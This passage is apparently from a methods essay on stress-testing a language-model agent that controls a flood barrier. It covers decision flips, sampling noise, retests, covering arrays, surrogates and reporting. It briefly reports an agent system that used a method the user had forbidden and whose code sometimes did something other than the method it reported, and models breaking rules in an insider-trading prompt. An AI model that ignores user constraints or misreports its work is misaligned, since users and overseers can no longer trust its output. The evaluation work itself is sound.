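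Most of these experiments varied how a prompt presents a decision. None tested combinations of a stated goal weight and a stated probability, as the barrier test does, but they are still a good reason to include presentation in the search. A tester could add five presentation features, such as the answer format and whether the prompt mentions a next turn, to the barrier's ten parameters. A covering array for all 15 takes only seven runs, not counting repeats to allow for the agent's randomness.

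## Telling a real flip from chance

Unlike a planner, a language-model agent draws the words of its answer at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "wait" on one run and "close" on the next. The sampling temperature controls how random the draws are, and in practice answers vary even at zero, where they should be repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a set of 500 software tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks over ten identical passes. They attribute this variation to details of the computation, such as rounding errors and the way servers group requests.

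Decisions also vary between runs of the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusal and compliance on 5–12% of prompts, depending on the model, across five random seeds at temperature 0, and on 12–24% at temperature 1. Some of these switches came from the program that graded the answers.

### Flips as changes in a rate

One changed answer proves little, so the tester has to compare rates. Let q(x) be the probability that the agent, at setting x, picks something other than its usual choice at the baseline. For the barrier, q(x) is the probability that it closes. A flip can mean that the majority changes, with q below 50% at the baseline and above 50% at x. It can also mean that q shifts by more than an amount stated beforehand, such as 20 percentage points.

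These definitions can give different results. If the agent goes from closing the barrier 45% of the time to 55%, the majority answer changes, although the agent behaves almost as before. A rise from 5% to 45% doesn't change the majority answer, even though the barrier now closes nine times as often. A barrier agent normally acts on a single answer, so its operators would probably care more about the second change.

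### False flips and fresh samples

Suppose the agent closes the barrier 30% of the time whatever the tester changes, so there are no real flips to find. The tester takes five samples at each setting, each costing one run, and counts a flip when at least three say "close". The probability of this is

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.16

A search over 240 settings would therefore produce about 39 false flips. The driving-planner study used that many settings and took five answers at each.

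Retesting those 39 settings with 50 fresh samples each removes nearly all of them. If the true closing rate is 30%, the chance of 26 or more closings in 50 is about 0.0009, so on average 0.04 false flips remain. The search takes 1,200 runs and the retest 1,950, for a total of 3,150, compared with 12,000 for taking 50 samples at every setting.

The retest needs fresh samples because the tester picked these settings for their high counts, which were partly luck. The 39 settings average 64% closings in their first five samples and 30% in the retest. Pooling the two sets would inflate the final figure.

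A retest can't recover flips that the first pass missed. A setting with a true rate of 60% has a 32% chance of showing fewer than three closings in five. Retesting every setting with at least two closings cuts this risk to 9%, but if the true rate is 30% everywhere, it means retesting about 113 settings instead of 39.

Real agents often have a clearer preference than this one. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two groups of people to save, and gave them questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. They took eight answers to each comparison, then repeated the whole baseline with nothing changed. The majority choice differed in 1.8% of the comparisons about saving people and 4.1% of those from BBQ. For the least steady model, it differed in 7.3%. At the two average rates,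 a search over 240 settings would report between four and ten false flips.

The repeat also gave Blandfort and colleagues a yardstick for real effects. Adding a short cue, usually one sentence in favour of one group, shifted choice rates by an average of 15.0 points in the first task and 17.7 in BBQ. Between the two identical baselines, the rates differed by only 1.1 and 1.7 points. (They measured this noise only with reasoning switched off.)

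*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a formal test. The test draws the same number of answers from the original prompt and the changed one and measures how much the two sets differ. It then shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles in which the groups differ at least as much as the real sets did. The paper's version compares the meaning of free text, but the method also works for plain choices. If the agent never closes in five baseline samples and closes in three of five after the change, 17% of shuffles produce a gap at least as large.

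Testing many settings requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest as a default, divides the usual 5% by the number of tests, giving about 0.02% for 240 settings. With five samples on each side, no result can pass, because even a switch from never closing to always closing has a p-value of 0.8%. Passing requires at least eight samples on each side. Blandfort and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict because it limits the expected share of false results among those reported. A tester who retests with fresh samples needs to correct only for the number of settings in the retest.

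### Why the most extreme result overstates the effect

Selection also inflates the size of the largest flip, even when the flip is real. The setting with the highest measured rate usually has both a high true rate and some luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this in programs that repeatedly adopt their best-scoring change. When the measurements share no common error, the best of K candidates overstates its true effect by an average of

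(1 − h²) · σ · κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.8 for 240 candidates.

Suppose the measured closing rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points and 100 samples per setting. Sampling noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance, so the highest measured rate is about 6 points too high. With five samples per setting and the same true differences between settings, it would be roughly 50 points too high.

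Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect in rankings of language models. They estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 173 entries, was 0.9 points too high, while the typical new record in 2025 beat the old one by 0.8 points. To check their correction for this effect, they used half of each benchmark's tasks to choose the winner and the other half to score it again. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Scores at the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low for the same reason, so a search also exaggerates how safe its safest setting is, but the retest figure avoids this bias.

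### More settings or more samples

The standard error of a rate q measured from n samples is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is the typical size of its random error. The last column of the table shows how far apart two measured rates must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With five samples, this is only a rough guide.

| Samples per setting | Standard error at 30% | Standard error at 50% | Significant gap, rates near 50% |
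|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 22 points | 62 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 5.0 points | 14 points |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 2.9 points | 8 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. With 1,200 runs, a tester can take five samples at each of 240 settings or 100 at each of 12. For the barrier with a closing cost of 14, 240 random settings have a 95% chance of including at least one in the flip region, compared with 14% for 12 settings. More samples per setting can't reveal a flip if none of the settings are in that region, so a search should start with many settings and few samples at each, then take more samples where a flip seems possible.

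Many settings are also better for estimating an average, such as how often the agent closes the barrier across all plausible nights. With M settings and R samples at each, the variance of the average is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / M

where σ_b² is the variance of the true rates between settings and σ_w² is the average variance of single answers within a setting. If the budget B = MR is fixed, this equals (Rσ_b² + σ_w²)/B, which is smallest when R is 1.

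*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found the same pattern in a multiple-choice knowledge test, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used its calls for new questions first, then for new wordings once the questions ran out. Some measures do benefit from repeats. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a variance formula in which one part of the noise stays constant at a fixed budget, but another falls as repeats increase.

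A tester can use early results to decide where to take later samples. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided a budget of 1,100 answers between new tasks and repeats on a coding benchmark. Their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. But *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that allocating samples based on a small pilot can be less efficient than dividing them equally. For example, a tester might take more samples only from settings whose first five answers varied. An agent that closes 30% of the time has a 17% chance of answering "wait" five times in a row, and the tester would then stop sampling that setting.

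### Pairing each change with its own baseline

The scenarios in a test also differ in details such as the tide and the number of waiting ships. If the tester tries a 5% surge probability on one set of nights and 9% on another, some of the difference in closing rates comes from the nights. Pairing avoids this by giving each changed case a baseline that is otherwise identical.

When a program generates the cases, it takes some care to make each altered case differ from its original only in the intended change. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities over fixed answers, generates cases such as customer complaints by filling templates with random names, amounts and dates. If the same sequence of random numbers also decided which complaints got an irrelevant extra sentence, each additional draw would shift all the later ones, and the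 names and amounts would change too. *Typedbench* therefore uses one random stream for the content and another for the changes, so every altered complaint has an exact clean counterpart. On 200 such pairs, putting the text in capitals reduced one small model's accuracy at routing complaints by 30.5 points.

The benefit comes from the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

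When the same nights make closing more likely in both versions, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. Suppose the agent closes on 60 of 200 nights at the baseline and on 76 after the change. If we treat these as separate samples, the rates differ by 8 points with a standard error of 4.7 points, which could easily be chance. But suppose we pair the nights and find that 18 switched from "wait" to "close" and only 2 switched the other way. McNemar's test, which Sharma and colleagues also use, uses only the nights that switched. If the change had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.04% of the time.

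Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the agent's own answers, so the tester also has to repeat each test and average the results. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two models answer 164 programming problems. Without pairing or averaging, their scores have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4.

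A tester who controls the sampler can also reuse the random draws. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same random numbers at each step and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. They proved that this always reduces the variance for a certain kind of sampler when each model must answer with one of two words. The proof should also apply to one model with two prompts, as long as the agent answers only "wait" or "close". Longer answers would probably benefit less, because the shared draws no longer line up once the texts diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of coding agents often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

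A baseline case and its changed version also can't be reliably compared if the company hosting the model updates it between the two runs. At the start of each session, Sharma and colleagues repeat a fixed set of 200 items and compare the answers with the last accepted run. They never merge results from before and after a detected change. Running each baseline case next to its changed version is another safeguard.

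### Separating wording from sampling noise

Five harmless rewordings will show different closing rates even if their true rates are identical. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, which crossed rewordings with levels of stakes, corrects for this by subtracting the variance that sampling alone would produce:

σ² = max(0, s² − q̄(1 − q̄)/n)

Here s² is the variance of the measured rates across the wordings, q̄ is their average and n is the number of samples per wording. Without the correction, a perfectly stable agent with a rate near 50% would look less stable than one near 0% or 100%.

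Suppose five wordings, with 100 samples each, give closing rates of 42%, 47%, 50%, 53% and 58%. Their standard deviation is 6.0 points, which is a variance of 36.5 squared points. Sampling error accounts for 25 of that, and the remaining 11.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.4 points from the wording itself. Even 3.4 may be an overestimate, since five wordings with identical true rates would vary at least this widely about one time in five. Testing more wordings would resolve this better than taking more samples of the same five.

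### Temperature as a hidden parameter

At temperature T, a model picks each next word with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the model's score for that word. For a single choice between two words, a higher temperature moves the rate of each choice towards 50% but never past it. An agent that closes the barrier 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 would close it 16% of the time at 0.5 and about 1% at 0.2. The effect is harder to predict if the agent writes out its reasoning first, because temperature also changes the reasoning.

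*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* measured how often models broke the rules in the insider-trading prompt, taking 300 samples at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke them in 5.3% of samples at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, then less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B rose from 1.7% at 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small declined slightly but stayed between 59% and 76%, and three other models essentially never broke the rules at any temperature.

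DeepSeek's shift of 48 points is about 15 times its standard error, so it easily counts as a flip under a 20-point rule. It doesn't show that the majority changed, because 53.3% is only about one standard error above 50%. The shift is also the highest of 11 results, so it is probably slightly overstated.

Temperature can affect an agent's ability as well as its choices. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0 and 31.4% at 1.0, while another solved about 64% at both 0 and 0.2.

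The tester should therefore use the temperature the agent will run at, and keep it the same for the baseline and every changed setting. Testing at zero in the hope of needing fewer repeats would have given DeepSeek an insider trading rate one tenth of its rate at 0.6. If the operators might change the temperature later, the tester should add it to the list of parameters with its own range, which raises d for the barrier from 10 to 11. The same applies to the model version and the software that connects the model to its tools.

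## Spending a fixed budget and reporting the result

What a tester can do with a fixed budget depends on the method and the number of parameters, d. The table applies the earlier budget formulas to decision models with 5, 20 and 100 parameters. The figures are for a planner. For a language-model agent, the tester must multiply them by the number of samples per setting.

| Method | Runs, d = 5 | Runs, d = 20 | Runs, d = 100 | Sure to find | Can miss | Needs the margin |
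|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time testing | 11 | 41 | 201 | A flip at one end of a single range, with the rest at baseline | Flips that need two changes | No |
| The same, plus one run with every parameter at its worst value | 12 | 42 | 202 | Any flip, if effects add | Flips that depend on interactions | Yes |
| Greedy chain, one pass | Up to 11 | Up to 41 | Up to 201 | Any flip, if effects add | Flips whose first step raises the margin | Yes |
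| Array of all pairs | 6 | 8 | 10 | A flip that two end values cause, whatever the rest do | Flips that need three changes | No |
| Array of all triples | 10 | 18 | 40 | A flip that three end values cause, whatever the rest do | Flips that need four changes | No |
| Random points | 299 | 299 | 299 | Nothing for certain, but a 95% chance of hitting a region with 1% of the space | Smaller regions | No |
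| Every corner | 32 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Any flip, if the margin is multilinear | Flips that occur only inside the ranges | No |

The condition "if effects add" also assumes that each parameter has its worst effect at one end of its range. The guarantee for every corner holds only if every corner is a possible combination of parameter values.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists sizes for arrays that cover triples only up to 13 parameters, but larger arrays can be built by doubling. To go from ten parameters to 20, the tester places two copies of the 12-run triple array side by side. The tester then adds six rows below, each made of a run from a pair array followed by the same run with high and low swapped. The result has 18 runs. Doubling three times from 13 parameters gives 40 runs for 100 parameters. Smaller arrays may exist. Adding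 a middle value to every parameter takes few extra runs if the tester only needs to cover pairs. The smallest such arrays have 11 runs for five parameters and 14 for ten, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019).

One-at-a-time testing does worst against the pair array at 100 parameters, where it takes 20 times as many runs. But it always finds a flip caused by moving one parameter to an end value while the others stay at baseline. An array can miss that flip if another parameter masks it.

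### Matching the method to the aim

Testers often pick the method they know. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) complain in *The future of sensitivity analysis* that their field is still "a paradigm defined largely by method rather than purpose". Corso and colleagues start from the purpose, separating finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A stress test has much the same three aims, with the nearest flip in place of the most likely failure.

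| Aim | If the margin is visible | If only choices are visible |
|---|---|---|
| Find one flip | Add up the single effects, run the worst corner, then start a few chains | Run a pair or triple array, then random points |
| Find the nearest flip | Follow the margin down to a flip, then move back towards the baseline | Find several flips, then halve the distance from each to the baseline |
| Estimate how common flips are | Random points, or subset simulation if flips are very rare | Random points |

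The time each run takes can override this table. With 20 parameters and a planner that answers in a millisecond, running every corner takes about 17 minutes, so there's no reason to use a more complicated method. At a second per run, it takes 12 days. With five parameters there are only 32 corners, so a tester can run them all even if each run is slow. With 100 parameters and slow runs, arrays and random points are the best start because the number of runs they need hardly depends on d. If the margin is visible, a few of Morris's passes can then show which parameters to drop.

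The flip nearest the baseline matters because it is usually the easiest to believe. Corso and colleagues describe a score for finding the most likely failure. The score is the margin, or something like it, until the search finds a failure, and then it becomes the failure's probability, so that the search looks for a likelier one. To find the nearest flip instead, a tester can replace probability with distance from the baseline, measured as a share of each parameter's range so that units don't matter.

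When only the AI's choices are visible, repeatedly halving the interval between the baseline and a known flip works well. Suppose we know from the array that the AI closes the barrier with a closing cost of 10 when w is 1.8 and p is 0.09. Halfway back to the baseline, at w = 1.4 and p = 0.07, the weighted damage is 9.8 and the AI waits. Three quarters of the way out, it closes the barrier again. Seven such steps place the boundary within 1% of the line's length, at about w = 1.41 and p = 0.071. For the barrier, this is also the nearest flip in any direction, but in general the search finds only the nearest flip along its line, so it's worth repeating from several known flips.

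### Letting a surrogate choose the next test

When real runs are expensive, a tester can fit a surrogate to the runs so far and use it to predict the margin at untested settings. The usual loop has four steps:

1. Run a first set of settings spread across the space.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results.
3. Score thousands of untested settings, for example by the predicted margin minus twice the standard deviation of the prediction.
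4. Run the setting with the lowest score, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.

The standard deviation keeps the search from neglecting settings whose margins are uncertain. A setting with a predicted margin of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 1. One with a predicted margin of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 scores −2, so the tester runs that one first.

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, warn that a surrogate adds its own uncertainty and hides how the inputs drive the output. Testers should therefore use a surrogate to choose which tests to run, but never as a substitute for the results. Even a surrogate that seems to fit well can miss a flip. In the barrier example, at a closing cost of 14, the best surrogate without an interaction term explains 90% of the variance in the margin, but the lowest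 margin it predicts anywhere is 1. A tester who trusted it would report that no flip exists. Running the test at the corner with that lowest prediction gives a measured margin of −2.2, which is a flip.

Whether a surrogate is worth the extra work depends on how many more failures it helps find. In *DreamTest*, where the surrogate predicts how a whole episode will unfold, each method could choose 50 configurations to run in the real simulator. On a self-driving task, the researchers ranked new candidates by their predicted chance of failure. They found 12.2 new failures by averaging the predictions of ten surrogates, 7.7 with a single surrogate, and 0.7 with the best method that didn't use a surrogate.

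The paper counts failures per simulator run, not per hour. Each run took a little over half a minute, so the method without a surrogate would need four to five more hours of simulation to match the single surrogate, which took about an hour to train. Matching the ten surrogates would take seven or eight more hours of simulation, but training them one after another takes about ten hours. On that task, training all ten is worthwhile only if the tester reuses them, or if a run is more expensive than half a minute of computer time, as a test with a physical robot is.

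A very accurate surrogate can also keep a search near failures it already knows. When *DreamTest* paired the ten surrogates with a genetic algorithm that started from known failures, about 37 of the 50 proposals failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of known failures. Some cruder surrogates found more new failures with the same algorithm. The researchers suspect that precise predictions kept the search close to one bad stretch of road. In another version, querying the surrogate took little compute, but the search took 30 to 40 hours because it repeatedly failed to build valid roads.

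Weak surrogates also waste effort, though less dramatically. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small language models to choose test items for estimating a larger model's error. With the weakest surrogates and the stronger target models, this did about as well as choosing items uniformly at random. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) gave a language-model agent an optimisation task with and without a surrogate. The surrogate added little where the agent could tune each input separately, though it made results vary less between random seeds. By the same reasoning, a surrogate adds little when the additive check already works.

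When the outcome is only pass or fail, even a simple surrogate can help a little. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of a GPT-4o airline agent on 70 scenarios. Their method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario, draws one rate from each range, multiplies it by a score for how much a failure would matter, and runs the scenario with the highest product. A logistic regression on features such as "involves a payment" gives an initial estimate for scenarios the method hasn't yet run.

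| Way of choosing trials | Share of best possible score, 50 trials | Share of best possible score, 700 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Equal turns for every scenario | 25% | 81% |
| Observed failure rate times importance | 82% | 99.9% |
| Random draws, no regression | 82% | 99.7% |
| Random draws with regression | 86% | 99.7% |

Nearly all the gain comes from rerunning important scenarios that have failed before, and the regression adds four points. The score counts every failed trial, so a method can score well by repeatedly running a few bad scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that more failures needn't mean more kinds of failure. A stress tester gains nothing from further repeats of a flip that a retest has already confirmed, and should count distinct flips rather than failed trials.

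### Automating the choice of method

A program could also choose the method. In *Learning to Choose*, Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026) built a team of language-model agents that picks a sensitivity method, writes and runs the code, and scores the result, mostly out of 100. A learning rule then favours methods that scored well on similar problems. Fixed rules also exclude Morris's method for problems with fewer than eight inputs, and favour screening the inputs first on unfamiliar problems with more inputs.

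In the main test by Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues, the system had 50,000 runs to find the important inputs of a function with 15 inputs. Over three sessions of five attempts each, the best score rose from 64.2 to 68.8 to 75.5. They present this as direct evidence that the system learns from earlier sessions, but the evidence is weak. The average score per session rose from 60.5 to 64.3, then fell to 62.7, and the last attempt scored lowest of all. One method, repeated at the same sample size, scored 64.2, 56.6 and 64.8 in the three sessions, so a rise of a few points could be chance. The best result came from giving that method twice as many samples.

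In a separate, more instructive test, the user asked for a method that does not rely on variance and explicitly ruled out Sobol' indices. The system chose Sobol' indices in all six runs. In two of the three runs without internal checks, the code implemented a different method from the one chosen, and one of these runs accidentally did what the user wanted. With the checks on, the code matched the choice every time, so all three runs used the method the user had forbidden.

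The experiments' budgets, between 15,000 and 100,000 model runs, are also too large for a test of a language-model agent. Sobol' indices for 20 parameters need 22 runs for every base setting, so 2,000 calls would cover only 90 base settings at one call per run. For now, a tester with about 2,000 calls is better off with a fixed plan.

### A plan for 20 parameters and 2,000 calls

Suppose the barrier's AI is a language-model agent, and the tester is unsure about 20 parameters and has a budget of 2,000 calls. Closing the barrier costs 14. As before, only w and p matter, though the tester doesn't know this. The agent closes the barrier 90% of the time inside the flip region and 5% of the time elsewhere.

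| Stage | Settings | Calls per setting | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless rewordings of the baseline | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Triple array, plus two extreme settings | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Random settings | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Follow-up of settings that answered "close" | Up to 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Four chains | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Retests | 5 | 50 | 250 |
| Reversals | 20 | 10 | 200 |
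| Check of the smallest set | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The array comes first because it takes few calls and can find a joint flip straight away. NIST publishes tables of ready-made arrays. One of the two extra settings puts every parameter at the end that the tester expects to favour closing, and the other puts every parameter at the opposite end. A triple array sets w and p high together at least twice, and each time there's a 99% chance that at least three of the five answers are "close". In this example, the tester will almost certainly see a flip within the first 300 calls.

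The search continues because the array tests only the ends of the ranges and doesn't show how common flips are. The tester next draws 600 settings independently from everything the plausibility rules allow and asks the AI once at each. About seven settings fall in the flip region, and the AI answers "close" at six or seven of them. It also answers "close" by chance at about 30 of the others. The tester separates the two groups by making five more calls at each of these 36 or so settings, since a setting with a 5% closing rate gives three closings out of five about once in 900 times.

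The chains are meant to find flips that are too rare to turn up in 600 random settings. They should start from settings that came close to flipping, for example with two closings out of five. In each chain, the tester changes each parameter once, in turn, towards the end of its range that they expect to favour closing, and asks the agent five times after each change. The tester keeps the change if the agent closes at least two more times than before. This is the weakest stage of the plan, because if the agent closes 30% of the time, about one in seven changes that have no effect will pass by luck. The agent's stated probabilities are a better guide if they have proved reliable. In this example the chains add nothing, because every flip has the same cause.

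Next, the tester retests five of the most promising settings with fresh samples, preferring settings that differ from one another over those with the five highest counts. With 50 samples per setting and 100 at the baseline, a rise from 5% to 25% is about three standard errors, so the retest can confirm a moderate shift.

Finally, the tester takes one confirmed flip and resets its parameters to the baseline one at a time, making ten calls after each reset. If the flip survives, the parameter stays at its baseline value. The earlier procedure instead restored each parameter's changed value before testing the next, which can miss parameters that matter. Suppose the agent closes when w is high and either the surge probability is high or a gate has jammed. If all three conditions hold, resetting only the surge probability or only the gate leaves the flip in place, so the earlier procedure would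 label both irrelevant. When resets accumulate, the first of the two stays at its baseline value, and the tester then finds that resetting the second undoes the flip.

For the barrier, the tester resets 18 parameters to the baseline, leaving only w and p changed. The last 50 calls confirm that changing those two alone is enough to flip the decision, and they also guard against a mistake at one of the ten-call steps. Resetting the parameters in a different order can leave a different and possibly smaller set, so the tester can claim only that each change in this set was necessary when they tried to undo it.

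### When no flip turns up

A clean search permits a claim about size. Finding a region that fills a fraction v of the space takes about 3/v independent random points for 95% confidence. Conversely, after n such points without a flip, the tester can say with 95% confidence that flips fill less than

3/n

of the space they sampled. For 100 points the limit is 3%, for 600 it is 0.5%, and for 2,000 it is 0.15%.

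Flips may still exist. For the barrier with a closing cost of 14, flips fill 1.2% of the space, and 100 random points miss all of them 29% of the time. The 3% bound is correct in that case, but the barrier still closes on some nights even though the tester has never seen it close. The bound is also on the share of the space, which can differ from the share of nights. If the tester draws settings in proportion to how often they occur, the bound applies to nights too, and 0.5% of nights is almost two a year.

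In the formula, n is the number of settings, not calls, so asking five times at each of 120 settings takes 600 calls but gives a limit of 2.5%. The limit is also higher if the agent flips unreliably. In the plan above, a setting where the agent closes 80% of the time passes both the first call and the follow-up about 75% of the time, so the limit rises from 0.5% to about 0.7%. If no setting reaches the retest stage, the tester can spend the last 500 calls on 400 more random settings and their follow-ups, which lowers the limit to about 0.4%.

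Chains and hand-picked points give no such bound, however many there are, because they are not chosen at random. The margin determines each chain's path. In the pump example, a chain that starts at the baseline ends at the wrong corner every time, so a thousand repeats would all find no flip. Surrogates and methods that move trials towards earlier failures give no such bound either. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario their method rarely ran is unexamined, not safe. An array with no flips does show that no combination of two or three of the tested end values always flips the decision, whatever the other parameters are. A tester who combines methods should calculate the bound from the random points alone.

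### What the report must contain

Readers can judge a search only if the report includes both what was searched and what was found. The core of a report on the barrier agent might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline and ranges, with evidence | w = 1, from 0.2 to 1.8, because the designers' past approvals fit any weight in that range; p = 0.05, from 0.01 to 0.09, from past forecasts |
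| Exclusions | High surge probability with calm air and a low tide; the number of random draws this rule rejected |
| Flip criterion | Closing rate at least 20 points above the baseline, fixed before the first call |
| Runs | 2,000 calls by stage, with random, guided and hand-picked settings listed separately; model version and temperature |
| Failed searches | Four chains, none of which led to a new kind of flip |
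| Retest results | Five settings retested, all five confirmed, fresh samples only |
| Smallest set of changes | Raising w and p together; the other 18 parameters at baseline |

The report should give the evidence for each range, because a cap of 1.5 on w would have hidden every flip at a cost of 14. For methods that change a parameter by a fixed step, the report should also give the step size. Razavi and colleagues note that step size can have a profound effect, which analysts generally overlook.

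Failed searches are the easiest to leave out of the report, but omitting them can make a true bound false. At a cost of 14, someone who runs three searches of 100 random points each has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result, and could report it as though it came from the only search they ran. The report should also include searches that crashed, or that stopped early because the results looked odd.

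A report should give the number of settings retested as well as the number that still flipped the decision. *DreamTest* reran configurations from the training logs with the finished agents, and the outcome changed for 2% of them in parking, 8% in walking and 10% in driving. Some of these changes came from the agents' further training and some from chance. A list of flips that nobody has retested on the current version of the agent will probably contain errors from both causes.

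The record should describe what actually ran, which may differ from what the tester planned. Despite the mismatches that Loachamin-Suntaxi and colleagues found, the code worked and produced plausible numbers, and the score was credited to the wrong method. Saving the exact prompt and answer for every call lets someone else check that the agent's prompt really contained 9% when the setting was labelled "p = 0.09".

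The smallest set of changes is the part that the barrier's operators can act on. It should come with the nearest values that flip the decision, if possible. For a planner at a cost of 14, these are about w = 1.67 and p = 0.084. An operator can then ask whether anyone would defend a weight of 1.67, and how many nights last winter had a forecast above 8%.
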